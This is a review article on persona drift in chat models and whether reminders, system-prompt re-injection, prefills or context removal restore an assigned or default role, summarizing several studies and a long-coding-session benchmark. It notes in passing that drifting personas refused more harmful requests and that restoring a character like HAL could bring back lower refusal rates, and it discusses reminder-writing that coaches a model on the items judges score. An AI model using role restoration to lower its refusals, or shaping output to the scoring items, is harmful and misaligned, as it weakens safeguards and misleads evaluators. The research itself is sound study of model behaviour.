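# Can reminding a language model of its role restore its behaviour?

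## Roles, system prompts and reminders in a model's context

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer as one party in a conversation. Its role, or persona, is the character and rules it is meant to follow. The role is usually a helpful AI assistant, but a business that builds on the model can assign a more specific one, such as a tutor or a travel agent with its own name and manner. A model can start giving answers that its role rules out after a long session, with a persistent user, or once the conversation contains enough bad examples. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change when this happens. Such a departure from the role is a destabilization, and one that builds up over a conversation without anyone trying to cause it is drift.

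One easy remedy is a role reminder, a short text inserted in the conversation that restates who the model is or how it should behave. Whether it could work depends on the information available to the model when it answers, which is less than many users suppose.

### What the model reads

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The software adds that token to the sequence and the model predicts again, until the answer is complete. Training a model for conversation doesn't change this procedure. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for open models, explains that a chat is still only a sequence of tokens. The library joins a list of messages into one text, with reserved markers that show whether each message is from the system, the user or the assistant. At the end it normally adds the marker that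 opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

Developers choose their own role markers. Hugging Face compares two chat models that were built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, but use different markers, and warns that either would do drastically worse with the wrong set. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study that puts identical text under different speaker labels, records the exact markers for every model because an effect that survives across such different formats cannot be an artifact of any one of them. Similarly, if a reminder works as a system message in a single model family, its effect might depend partly on that family's format.

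The whole sequence is the model's context and its only memory of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to the company's Claude models is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history again with each request. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic store the transcript between requests instead. Developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so experimenters can give a model a record of bad answers it never gave and see how it continues. A conversation in an ordinary product can also contain messages from different models. In Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts*, the instructions for the company's own chat apps include a notice that the person can switch models partway through, so earlier messages in which the assistant identifies as a different model may still be accurate.

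Text can also drop out of the context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, says that ChatGPT truncates a conversation that has grown too long for the model, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model still has. So when a model stops following an instruction, the instruction may still be in context but have little influence, or it may be gone. A reminder repeats the instruction in the first case and supplies missing information in the second, where we would expect it to make some difference.

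The system prompt is the set of instructions from the operator, the business or person deploying the model. It comes before the conversation, and models are trained to give it priority. OpenAI ranks its own messages first, then the developer's, then the user's, and gives no authority to the assistant's earlier messages or the output of tools. It reserves the word "system" for its own messages and calls the equivalent of a system prompt a developer message. Within one level, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts. Under these rules, a model's lapses twenty messages ago should not affect its behaviour now, and OpenAI states that the assistant should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. OpenAI also concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document that sets out these rules. All the messages still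 go into one sequence, and nothing in the format stops a user's tokens from affecting what the model does with the operator's.

### Default roles and assigned roles

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how a chat model acquires a default role. By learning to predict all kinds of text during pre-training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters. Post-training then refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. Context alone can produce a rough version of this role. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and a model with only pre-training responded in the style of the samples.

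An assigned role comes from text in the context, most often a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared assigned roles with the default role inside three open models. For the default role, they asked each model questions with no system prompt or with a bland one such as "Respond as yourself". For assigned roles, they used system prompts for 275 characters, from gamers to oracles. When the assigned role was close to the default, as with a lawyer or a debugger, the models typically took it on while still presenting themselves as an AI, so a model can adopt an assigned role without losing its default one. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default.

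In deployed products, the system prompt also describes part of the default assistant role. The one Anthropic publishes for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the model's name and maker, and even specifies when it may use an emoji. But a reminder that the model is an AI assistant can still be very short, because training has already put most of what it refers to into the weights. A tutor's name and rules exist only in the context, so a reminder of them has to restate them.

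### Where a reminder can go

Suppose a language school deploys a chat model as Inès, a French tutor. Under its system prompt, the model must reply in simple French and correct every mistake the student makes. The student writes in French for a while, then asks for one explanation in English. The model complies. Twenty messages later, it is answering entirely in English and has stopped correcting mistakes. The student then asks, in faulty French, when to use *savoir* and when to use *connaître*.

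The school could add a reminder to the system prompt. This would give it the operator's authority but put it as far as possible from the answer it is supposed to affect, with all the English in between. A newer option is to put a system message in the middle of the conversation, just after the student's question. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, such a message has the same authority as the system prompt and takes precedence over it where they conflict. The school can also set the message to apply for one turn only, after which the model no longer receives its text and old copies do not pile up. Anthropic says that stating what has changed is more effective than ordering Claude to ignore what the user said, because it trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user. For Inès, "this lesson is in French" may be a better reminder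 than "disregard the request for English".

The reminder could go in the user turn instead. The student might type it, or the school's software might add it to the student's message without the student seeing it. If the wording and position are the same, the model receives the same tokens either way. The reminder has only a user's authority there, but it is right next to the question. For very long conversations, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends the user turn for reminders that developers used to write into the model's own answer.

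That older method is a prefill, which is text at the start of the model's answer or reasoning that the model must continue. In Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character*, a guide from 2024, a career coach's answer opens with the tag "Joe from AI Career Coach Co.", and Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character with role prompting and prefilling*, from 2025, recommends such tags especially for long conversations. The school would start the answer with "Inès, French tutor". The model would then be partway into an answer with Inès's name on it, without having been given an order. Anthropic's interface now rejects prefills for every model after the Claude 4.5 generation, but developers can still use them with open models, where they can prefill either the answer or the reasoning that precedes it. Prefilling the answer closes the reasoning before the model has added anything to it. In either case, experimenters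 cannot count the words they supplied as evidence that the role has come back.

In any of these places except the prefill, the school might re-inject the full system prompt instead of inserting a short reminder. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the system prompt before each user message with a set probability. They did this from the beginning of the conversation, so their method is mainly a way of preventing drift rather than restoring a role the model has already left.

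### Removing the context, or changing the model

Every kind of reminder adds text and leaves the twenty English messages in place, whereas context removal takes them out. The school can delete them, cut the conversation back to the point before the model began slipping into English, or rewrite the model's answers in French. The model then has no sign that Inès gave in. However, the student may lose something useful, such as a message establishing that they have an exam on Friday. Removal can also require more computation. Providers store the work already done on an unchanged beginning of the conversation, and Anthropic warns that editing or removing an earlier message makes that stored work useless from the point of the edit onward. On its recent models, the edit also invalidates the reasoning attached to later answers. Operators therefore have a practical reason to append a reminder even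 where deletion would work better.

Researchers can also change the model instead of the text in its context. One way is to steer its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a context, in a chosen direction while it writes. Lu and colleagues, for instance, keep activations within a normal range along a direction associated with the Assistant. This requires access to the model's internals, which a school renting a model through an interface does not have. Another way is to change the model's weights through further training, which affects every later conversation, including those in which nothing was wrong. *An Introduction to Character Training*, an RLHF Book lecture on how developers shape a model's personality, ranks prompting below activation steering and training in both effect and effort, and says that prompting "gets shockingly far, but not stable".

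### Two explanations of why roles slip

One common explanation is that early instructions lose influence as text accumulates. Li and colleagues proposed that this happens because the system prompt gets a shrinking share of the model's attention, the weighting by which it draws on earlier tokens.

The other explanation is that the context acts as evidence about which character is speaking. For example, a tutor who has answered in English twenty times is probably a tutor who answers in English. This fits Marks and colleagues' account, in which a model predicts what a certain character would write next. Later work turns the idea into a formula.

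Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about reminders. If the only problem is that the rules are far from the question, repeating them close to it should fix most of the problem, and twenty messages in flawless French should weaken an unrelated rule about as much as twenty in English. If the English answers are evidence, their content matters, and a reminder is one more piece of evidence against twenty others, so deleting those answers should work better than adding a reminder.

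### What would count as recovery

People who report that a reminder "worked" may mean several things, the weakest being that it changed the next answer. Suppose the model, as Inès, corrects nine mistakes out of ten in a fresh conversation, one out of ten after the slide into English, and five out of ten once the school inserts a reminder. The reminder had an effect, but it only partly restored the tutor's behaviour.

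Recovery means a return to the clean baseline, which is how the same model answers the same question under the same system prompt without the destabilizing context. Here the baseline is about nine in ten. Establishing recovery takes repeated runs, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A reminder can also overshoot. A tutor who starts correcting sentences that were right, or who says in every line that she is Inès, may score higher than the undisturbed model on a crude measure of being in character, but she has not returned to the baseline.

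To test whether the change lasts, the school would have to ask more questions five or ten messages later, without repeating the reminder. If the model returns to English, it has relapsed. If it needs a reminder before every answer, including one may still be a good product decision, since it takes only a few tokens, but the results would support the narrower claim that the model keeps to its role while the reminder is present. A single good answer straight after a reminder is consistent with either that or a lasting recovery.

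The effect of a reminder depends on whether the student keeps asking for English. If the student has gone back to asking about verbs, only the record of the earlier exchange still makes the model more likely to answer in English. If the requests continue, each concession the model makes adds to that record, while the reminder gets further from the latest message. A reminder that restores the French in the first case may therefore fail within two messages in the second. This difference matters in all the experiments on reminders, because a recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the pressure on the model continued.

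## Scheduled reminders in long simulated conversations

The attention explanation of drift comes from an experiment with two chatbots, reported in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later version of their paper on persona drift. The researchers gave two copies of one model different system prompts and let them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might have to sound joyful in every reply and the other to reply in French. To test the French speaker at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer between 0 and 1, in this case by how likely it was to be in French.

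Across 200 such conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen. Distance from the original instruction can't by itself explain this second change. If a model merely stopped following an instruction to reply in French, it should return to its ordinary English, without adopting the joyful tone that its partner's prompt asked for.

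### Attention decay and split-softmax

Li and colleagues also measured what share of a model's attention went to the system prompt, using one part of a smaller Llama 2 model. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply each time its partner had spoken. They call this attention decay. Simple dilution would not explain the pattern, because if the model spread its attention evenly over the context, the share would shrink with every new token, whoever wrote it. They explain the decay mathematically for a simplified model, in which the model's own words stay close to the prompt in the space of internal representations, while a user's words can be far from it. They caution that although attention to the prompt and obedience to it fell in the same conversations, this does not establish that one fall caused the other.

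Split-softmax, a remedy based on this idea, pushes the model's attention to the system prompt back up. It replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else to compensate. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The method leaves the text in the context unchanged, but the operator needs access to the model's internals.

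Any of these methods can make a model worse at other things if applied too strongly. Li and colleagues therefore compared split-softmax with system-prompt repetition at settings that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge exam by the same number of points. Averaged over a conversation, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repetition did. Split-softmax did better in the early turns, but repetition did better in the later ones, where drift is worst. Repetition also used up a good part of the context window. The comparison covered one model and five system prompts, so the difference between early and late turns may not appear with others.

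### Drift that levels off

Eight rounds are too few to tell whether drift keeps growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a steady level, and that reminders lower the level. They measured drift as a divergence, D, between two sets of probabilities for the next token: those of the model under test, and those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation and the original goal. D is zero when the two agree exactly. They describe its change from one turn to the next as

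D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is how much the divergence D systematically tends to rise or fall from its current level, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder, which is zero on turns without one. If g is negative when D is high and positive when D is low, D hovers around an equilibrium where its expected change is zero.

On this account, a single reminder has no lasting effect. It lowers D, but the same tendency that kept drift from growing then pushes D back up to its old equilibrium. If each turn closes half the gap, a quarter of the benefit remains after two turns and about 3% after five. Only regular reminders lower the level at which D settles.

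Dongre and colleagues tested reminders by having three open models play customers with a fixed goal in simulated shop and airline conversations, and restating the goal at turns 4 and 7. Averaged over all turns, divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 6 to 12%. Another model rated how well the customer kept to its profile and goal, and this rating rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. In some cases the drift resumed after the reminder.

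The evidence for an equilibrium with a restoring pull is weaker. Dongre and colleagues estimated the pull by checking whether divergence tends to fall after being high. It does, but the same would be true of numbers that vary at random around a fixed average, because an unusually high number will probably be followed by a lower one. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the fitted slope of −1.05 and the 49% of variance explained are almost exactly what such random numbers would give. The data support the claim that drift stopped growing in these short conversations, but they don't do much to explain why. Dongre and colleagues also report that reminders consistently lower the equilibrium, but their estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

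### Repeating the rule after a lapse

In both of these experiments the reminders arrived whether or not the model had broken its instructions. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, sent reminders only after an answer broke a rule. They gave models rules that a program can check, such as starting every answer with "Indeed" or never using the word "hate". They put the rule in the user's first message and did not test system prompts. They filled the conversation with answers that followed the rule, inserted one that broke it five turns before the test question, and let the model answer the questions in between. Whenever an answer broke the rule, the next user message repeated the rule, a remedy they call reinstruction.

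In 25-turn conversations, Gemma 2 27B followed the rule 68% of the time when every earlier answer had obeyed it, but only 34% of the time after a single lapse. Reinstruction raised this to 78%, a full recovery. Llama 3 70B barely declined after a lapse. Averaged over three conversation lengths, it scored 81% with no lapse, 80% after one and 84% with reinstruction. Two smaller models scored two or three points lower with reinstruction than with no lapse. The models were reminded again after each new lapse, possibly right before the test question, so these figures don't measure how long a recovery lasts without further reminders. The improvement of "up to 79%" in the paper's abstract comes from a change to the attention mechanism, which also made the smallest Gemma model much worse.

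Rewriting the bad answer to obey the rule, a form of context removal, brought Gemma 2 27B only to 41% in the 25-turn conversations. A perfect rewrite should have made the conversation much like the undisturbed one, where the model reached 68%, so the model that did the rewriting probably often broke the rule itself.

Reminders were much less effective when *every* earlier answer had broken the rule. In these 50-turn conversations, Llama 3 70B followed the rule 16% of the time when it appeared only at the start and 31% when every user message repeated it. When no message stated the rule but every earlier answer obeyed it, the model followed it 59% of the time. Some rules are easy to follow by accident, but that applies to all three figures. The model's past answers influenced it more than the repeated instruction did, as we would expect if it treats them as evidence of its character.

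### Six ways to treat a drifting student

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B in the role of a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek also played the friend. The persona description listed symptoms such as losing focus, missing deadlines and interrupting people. The student had these symptoms often in the high-intensity version and sometimes in the moderate one. The study included 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, 14 from each side.

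After every four turns, the same four models acted as judges, rating the student's symptoms in those turns only, without seeing the persona description. They used 18 items from a clinical questionnaire, each scored from 0 to 3, so totals could range from 0 to 54. The judges' ratings were averaged at each of the seven checkpoints in a conversation.

One condition was a control with no intervention. Two used a two-sentence reminder that begins "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt" and asks the model to let those characteristics show naturally. Two others inserted the full persona description again. For each text, one condition inserted it on a fixed schedule, after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6, and the other inserted it only when the rating had moved about 4.3 points or more from the conversation's first rating. The sixth condition was also triggered by drift, but a separate model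 wrote a new instruction about the behaviours that had changed.

The model received each of these texts for only one reply. The software then removed the text but left that reply in the conversation.

| Condition | First rating | Last rating | Points lost per checkpoint after the second | Reduction in that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
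| Short reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Re-injection, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Re-injection, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific instruction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

Every intervention slowed the drift, but none brought the student back to its starting point. The percentages are reductions in the rate of decline after the second checkpoint, because no intervention could act earlier. By then the student in the control condition had already lost about 8 of the 20 points it would lose, which is why the condition with an 87% reduction still ended nearly 8 points below its first rating.

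On the fixed schedule, the ratings zigzagged. They fell by an average of 0.55 points between checkpoints separated by a short reminder, rose by 0.82 when there was a re-injection, and fell by about 5 when there was neither. Part of the difference comes from the steep early decline, which always happened before the first reminder. Even with 8 points set aside for that decline, the other unprompted intervals lost roughly three or four points each. The effect largely faded once the inserted text was gone, even though the more symptomatic reply was still in the context. The last scheduled reminder also came just before the last rating, so the final scores probably overstate how well the fixed schedule worked.

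Waiting for drift before intervening brought no clear benefit. The triggered versions lost 0.11 fewer points per checkpoint, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.29. They also used more reminders, with four re-injections or five short reminders in the typical conversation, against three on the fixed schedule. Triggered timing did better at checkpoints 4 and 6, but those are the checkpoints with no fresh reminder under the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues note that a trigger can respond only after drift has happened, and that theirs went off so often that it was hardly selective. A stricter threshold might do better.

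The choice of text mattered somewhat more. Re-injection reduced drift by 0.28 points per checkpoint compared with the short reminder. The advantage was about the same size for both versions of the student, but it was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two. For the moderate student, the short reminder did not significantly slow drift even compared with no intervention. Leins and colleagues suggest that a general reminder may be enough to revive a vivid persona but offers too little guidance for a subtle one.

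The 35% reduction is an average over the four models, and the results are broken down only by symptom intensity. The average could include a model on which re-injection does almost nothing, since the benefit of reinstruction in Robinette and colleagues' experiment ranged from about 4 to 31 points depending on the model.

### Why specific instructions may have worked better

An earlier study by the same group may help explain why telling a model to remember its persona achieved so little. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models play similar students and, at three points in a nine-turn conversation, asked the model to fill in a symptom questionnaire about itself. They did this in a separate copy of the conversation so that the questions could not act as reminders later. The self-reports barely changed, but when judges read only what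 the high-intensity student said to its friend, their ratings of its symptoms fell by 4 points on a 36-point scale. The model could still describe the role when asked, so the description was available to it, but it showed less of the role in ordinary conversation.

When the researchers replaced the friend's free replies with fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, the fall shrank from 4 points to 0.1. Well-chosen questions may keep a model in its role. But Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also suggest that free conversation may move to subjects where symptoms don't come up, giving judges less to rate even though the persona hasn't weakened. In the later experiment, the friend had instructions to stay on those three subjects, which reduces the problem. But a student can talk about homework at length without mentioning a missed deadline, and this may account for some of the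 decline in Leins and colleagues' control condition.

The behaviour-specific instructions addressed both possibilities. The model that wrote them received the persona description, the last four messages, and a table comparing the current rating on each of the 18 items with the rating at the first checkpoint. It then wrote two to four sentences on what to express more or less strongly in the current situation. For example, if the student had stopped interrupting its friend, the model could write an instruction to interrupt.

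It is too early to credit the 87% to specific wording, because this condition also differed from re-injection in that the text took account of the recent conversation and drew on the item ratings, and a second model helped turn the persona into behaviour. Leins and colleagues did not test any of these differences separately, and they did not try behaviour-specific instructions on a fixed schedule.

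The method also risks teaching to the test, because the model writing the instructions knew which 18 items the judges would score and the target for each. A student coached on those items could get a steady rating without matching the persona more faithfully in any other respect. The judges' close agreement with one another doesn't rule this out, since they all scored the same items. The result would be more convincing if human raters saw the same improvement using a different measure of the persona. Testing versions that withheld the ratings or the recent messages would then show which of them the model needs to write the instructions.

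### Assigned personas and the default assistant

A chat model normally talks very differently from a student with frequent ADHD symptoms. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues told the models only that they were students, judges rated their symptoms at 4.4 out of 36, compared with 21.1 for the high-intensity persona. In the later experiment, the models were therefore probably drifting back towards their default behaviour, with the reminders working against their training.

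Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, observed this kind of slide over more than 100 rounds of conversation. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As the conversations went on, the models' scores on a personality test moved from the character's towards those of the same model with no persona. The shift was largest when users brought practical tasks instead of asking the characters about themselves. The models also refused more harmful requests as the shift progressed. The study did not test reminders, but using one to restore a role like HAL could plausibly bring back the lower refusal rate along with the character's voice.

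The default assistant drifts in the opposite direction, away from the behaviour that training made likely, so something in the conversation has to cause the drift. Lu and colleagues gave their models no system prompt and found the largest departures in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. In coding and writing, the models stayed within their usual range. Reminding the model that it is an AI assistant therefore reinforces its training against the influence of the conversation. This might work better than a reminder to be an inattentive student, and the effect might last longer, because training doesn't pull a restored assistant back out of its role. The reminder might also do very little if the user's next message pulls the model away from that role as strongly as the last one did.

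Leins and colleagues left default personas out of the experiment because earlier work had found little drift in them, so their percentages don't show which of these possibilities is correct. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built on long coding sessions, tests the default assistant more directly, using a single reminder.

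## One short reminder after a long coding session

In a long coding session, a model reads files, runs commands and fixes errors for hours, and the user rarely asks it anything about itself. *ContextEcho* tests whether the model would still answer such questions the way an assistant does, and whether a reminder of about 78 tokens restores those answers. The first version appeared in May 2026 with records of three real sessions, and a later version added many more. After the reminder, scores rose almost to the maximum and were still there a hundred messages later. This reported effect is much larger than any in the student experiments, but it is less clear what the scores measure.

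### Copying a session to question it

The researchers asked each question in a copy of a conversation, as Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did with their symptom questionnaire. They cut the record of a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at a chosen message and gave the model under test the text before the cut, followed by a request to set the coding task aside and a single question. They saved the answer and discarded the copy, so every question started from the original record. They cut the main session, which had 9,643 messages, at 12 points.

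Most of the tested models had not written the record themselves. GPT and Gemini models received a context in which Claude had done all the work. The standard test used a window of about 30,000 characters, so a model did not normally receive thousands of messages.

The main measure uses five questions, such as whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer without seeing the context, from 0 (a firm first-person claim) to 3 (a fully hedged assistant's answer). One question asks for the model's favourite programming language. After neutral filler text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "I don't have personal preferences or favorites in the way humans do" and described what Python is good for, which scored 3. Halfway through the coding session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant", which scored 0.

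The filler is as long as the session text, which separates the effect of the session's content from the effect of having a lot of text in the context. The drift gap is the difference between the two averages:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the session

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. On questions with one correct answer, such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models the researchers checked.

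### An early shift that does not build up

Of the 23 models in the first version, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30, the researchers' threshold for drift. These 17 models came from nine of the ten developers. Models from the same developer often had very different gaps. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05 and Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83. Reasoning models did not drift consistently more or less than others.

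The shift can come early. Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after the first message. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by the fifth message, and Sonnet 4.6's gap grew from almost zero at the fifth message to 0.68 at the twenty-fifth. After that, the gaps fluctuated without rising steadily.

The later version repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions from 29 donors, some of whom had used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI. The gap did not clearly grow in any session, and on average it was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. The score barely changed when the researchers shuffled a session's messages or swapped in an unrelated real session. So the models seem to be reacting to the kind of text in the context rather than to a long history. This is hard to explain as the fading of early instructions and fits better with the idea that context is evidence about who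 is speaking. An assistant in the middle of practical engineering work may well have opinions about Python.

In September 2026 the researchers added three newer models and tested each on ten sessions. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of any model so far, at 1.20. Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16, and GPT-6 Astra had almost none, at 0.01.

### Why compaction did not reset it

When a session nears the model's context limit, a coding agent compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Because this removes context automatically, an operator might hope that it also clears up drift. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.02).

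If drift doesn't accumulate, compaction has little to clear. Compaction is also a weak test of removing context, because the summary still describes the same work. In the main session, the researchers took the "after" copy 100 messages past the compaction. Sonnet 4.6 needed only 25 messages to drift at the start of the session, so it could have reset at the compaction and drifted again before they took the copy.

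### The anchor

The reminder, which the researchers call an anchor, is a short exchange inserted between the session and the question. The user tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and should give commands on a single line, and the assistant acknowledges this. The user then asks for a command to list the files in a directory, and the assistant replies with only the command. The model under test writes neither of the assistant messages.

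The anchor brought nearly all 23 models close to the maximum score. For four Claude models, the researchers also tried putting the identity reminder in the system prompt. The table gives average scores over the 12 points in the main session.

| Model | After filler | After the session | Session, with anchor | Session, with reminder in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
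| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 | 2.73 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 | 2.50 |

The anchor did slightly better than the system prompt on all four. The researchers suggest that a recent exchange influences the model more than instructions much earlier in the context. Anthropic puts reminders in a similar place in its chat apps. The instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, dated April 2026, describe a reminder for long conversations that is added to the end of the user's message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that the reminder was still in use that September. The model is supposed to follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

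The anchor's two halves, an identity sentence and an example, affect different behaviours. The identity sentence alone, at about 30 tokens, earned a top score on three of the four Claude models, and a 200-token version did about as well as the standard one. But when the researchers asked for one command with no explanation, models that had received only the identity sentence complied about 30% of the time. The example alone raised compliance to about 95% but did not improve the answers about preferences, while the full anchor improved both.

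To test how long the effect lasts, the researchers first put up to 20 routine exchanges, such as "run the tests" and "done", between the anchor and the question. Sonnet 4.5 scored 3 on all five questions however many exchanges came between. In a larger test on Sonnet 5, the recorded session continued for about 100 assistant messages after the anchor, and the scores stayed near the maximum. With a different reminder, which restated the user's original goal for the session, scores gradually fell towards the level seen with no reminder.

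On Dongre and colleagues' account, the benefit should soon have faded, as it did for Leins and colleagues' students. But Leins and colleagues deleted each reminder after one reply, while the anchor stayed in the context throughout. The next hundred messages, which came from the old record, also contained no arguments against the anchor, because the user was asking for code. If a compaction removed the anchor's text, there would be much less reason to expect the effect to last.

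### Did it restore the role, or dictate the answer?

The anchor raised Sonnet 4.5's score past its clean baseline. The session lowered the score by 0.64 points, and the anchor then raised it by 2.17, to twice what the model scored after filler. Opus 4.1 had nothing to recover from, since it stated preferences freely after both filler and the session, but the anchor still raised its score from 0.93 to 2.77.

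Filler is arguably the wrong baseline, because it also affects how a model answers. Across the 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's gap was about 0.17 against filler but 0.68 against an empty context. The anchor seems to go too far even against an empty context. In a smaller set of ten sessions, Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 without a reminder and 2.91 with the anchor. Adding 0.68 to 1.54 gives an empty-context baseline of about 2.2, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sets of sessions.

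The obvious explanation is that the anchor supplies the answer. It states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the test asks for the model's favourite language and the code it finds most beautiful. The judge gives full marks for disclaiming preferences, so a model could score 3 by following the latest relevant instruction, even if nothing else about its behaviour had changed. The persistence result has the same problem, because it may show only that a model can apply a clear instruction from a hundred messages ago when a question relates to it. A better test would use a reminder that didn't mention preferences, or ask about parts of the role that the reminder left out.

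The researchers tested whether any inserted exchange would have worked as well. They wrote placebo reminders with the same four-message structure as the anchor, but about unit conversions, headings for notes or short numbered lists. On the same ten sessions, these scored 2.00, 1.90 and 2.16 respectively. The anchor scored 0.91 points higher than the unit conversions, so its content matters and accounts for about two-thirds of its total effect. The unit conversions produced the remaining third.

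Repeating the instruction worked just as well as the anchor. When the researchers put the anchor's instruction before the session and again just before the question, without the example, Sonnet 5 scored 2.99. This method is close to the scheduled repetition in earlier experiments, and *ContextEcho* claims no advantage for the anchor over it on these questions. The anchor is practical, though, because an operator can insert it once, in the middle of a session.

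The placebo did as well as the anchor on output format. The researchers asked Sonnet 5 for data in four strict formats that the anchor never mentions, such as a table with exact column names, and a program checked the results. They used the 20 sessions with the largest drift gaps from the two coding agents, ten from each.

| Inserted text | Correct format immediately after | Correct format about 100 messages later |
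|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Anchor | 95.0% | 85.4% |
| Placebo (unit conversions) | 97.1% | 81.7% |

Averaged over both points, the anchor beat the placebo by 0.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3.8 to 5.6. So reminding the model who it was added no measurable benefit here. Any brief exchange with tidy output had the same effect, presumably because it gave the model a fresh example to continue. After a hundred messages the benefit had mostly gone, but the answers about preferences hadn't changed. We'd expect that difference if the anchor's lasting effect comes from the instruction it contains and not from a general return to the assistant role.

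### What the judges disagreed about

All of the drift scores so far come from one judge, Sonnet 4.6. Its scores for Sonnet 5's answers across the 57 sessions gave an average gap of 0.17. A GPT judge's scores gave −0.12, meaning the sessions made the model sound slightly more like an assistant, and combining five judges gave 0.04. Sonnet 5's average drift may therefore be close to zero. Fable 5.1's gap of 0.16 is about the same size as the 0.17 and also comes from Sonnet 4.6, so it deserves similar caution.

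Larger gaps are more reliable. When Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 scored the same answers from 19 of the original models, they gave identical scores only 61% of the time, but both measured an average gap of 0.32. In a small sample, they seemed to disagree about whether Haiku 4.5 drifted at all, but with 250 answers, one judge measured a gap of 0.90 and the other 0.82. In the later tests, changing the judge did not change the order of the models either.

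The researchers also checked the judges' results with a program that measures six features of an answer, including its length, paragraph breaks and how often it uses phrases like "as an AI" or "I prefer". On 600 answers from Sonnet 4.5, the main pattern in these features separated the answers in much the same way as the judge did, so the drift is unlikely to exist only in a judge's opinion. But counting "as an AI" and "I prefer" relies on the same idea of how an assistant should talk, so the program can't show that the idea is right.

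An experiment on Qwen 3 32B gives some reason to doubt it. The researchers steered the model's activations back towards the Assistant end of the direction that Lu and colleagues had identified. The internal measurement recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24. The steering may have damaged the answers, but the researchers didn't check their fluency. It's also possible that sounding like an assistant on these five questions has little to do with that measurement.

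### Whether this drift does any harm

An assistant that calls Python its favourite language has not clearly broken a rule. OpenAI tells the assistant in its Model Spec (2025) to respond to matters of personal preference with casual conversation. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an earlier prompt for Anthropic's chat apps, in which Anthropic told Claude to answer innocuous questions about its preferences as if they were hypothetical. In the April 2026 prompt, Anthropic says that Claude needn't deny having political opinions, though it may decline to share them. These prompts don't apply to the developer interface, where the researchers tested the Claude models. Still, neither company asks in this guidance for the disclaimer that earns a 3, so a model that answers "Python" may be doing what its developer wanted.

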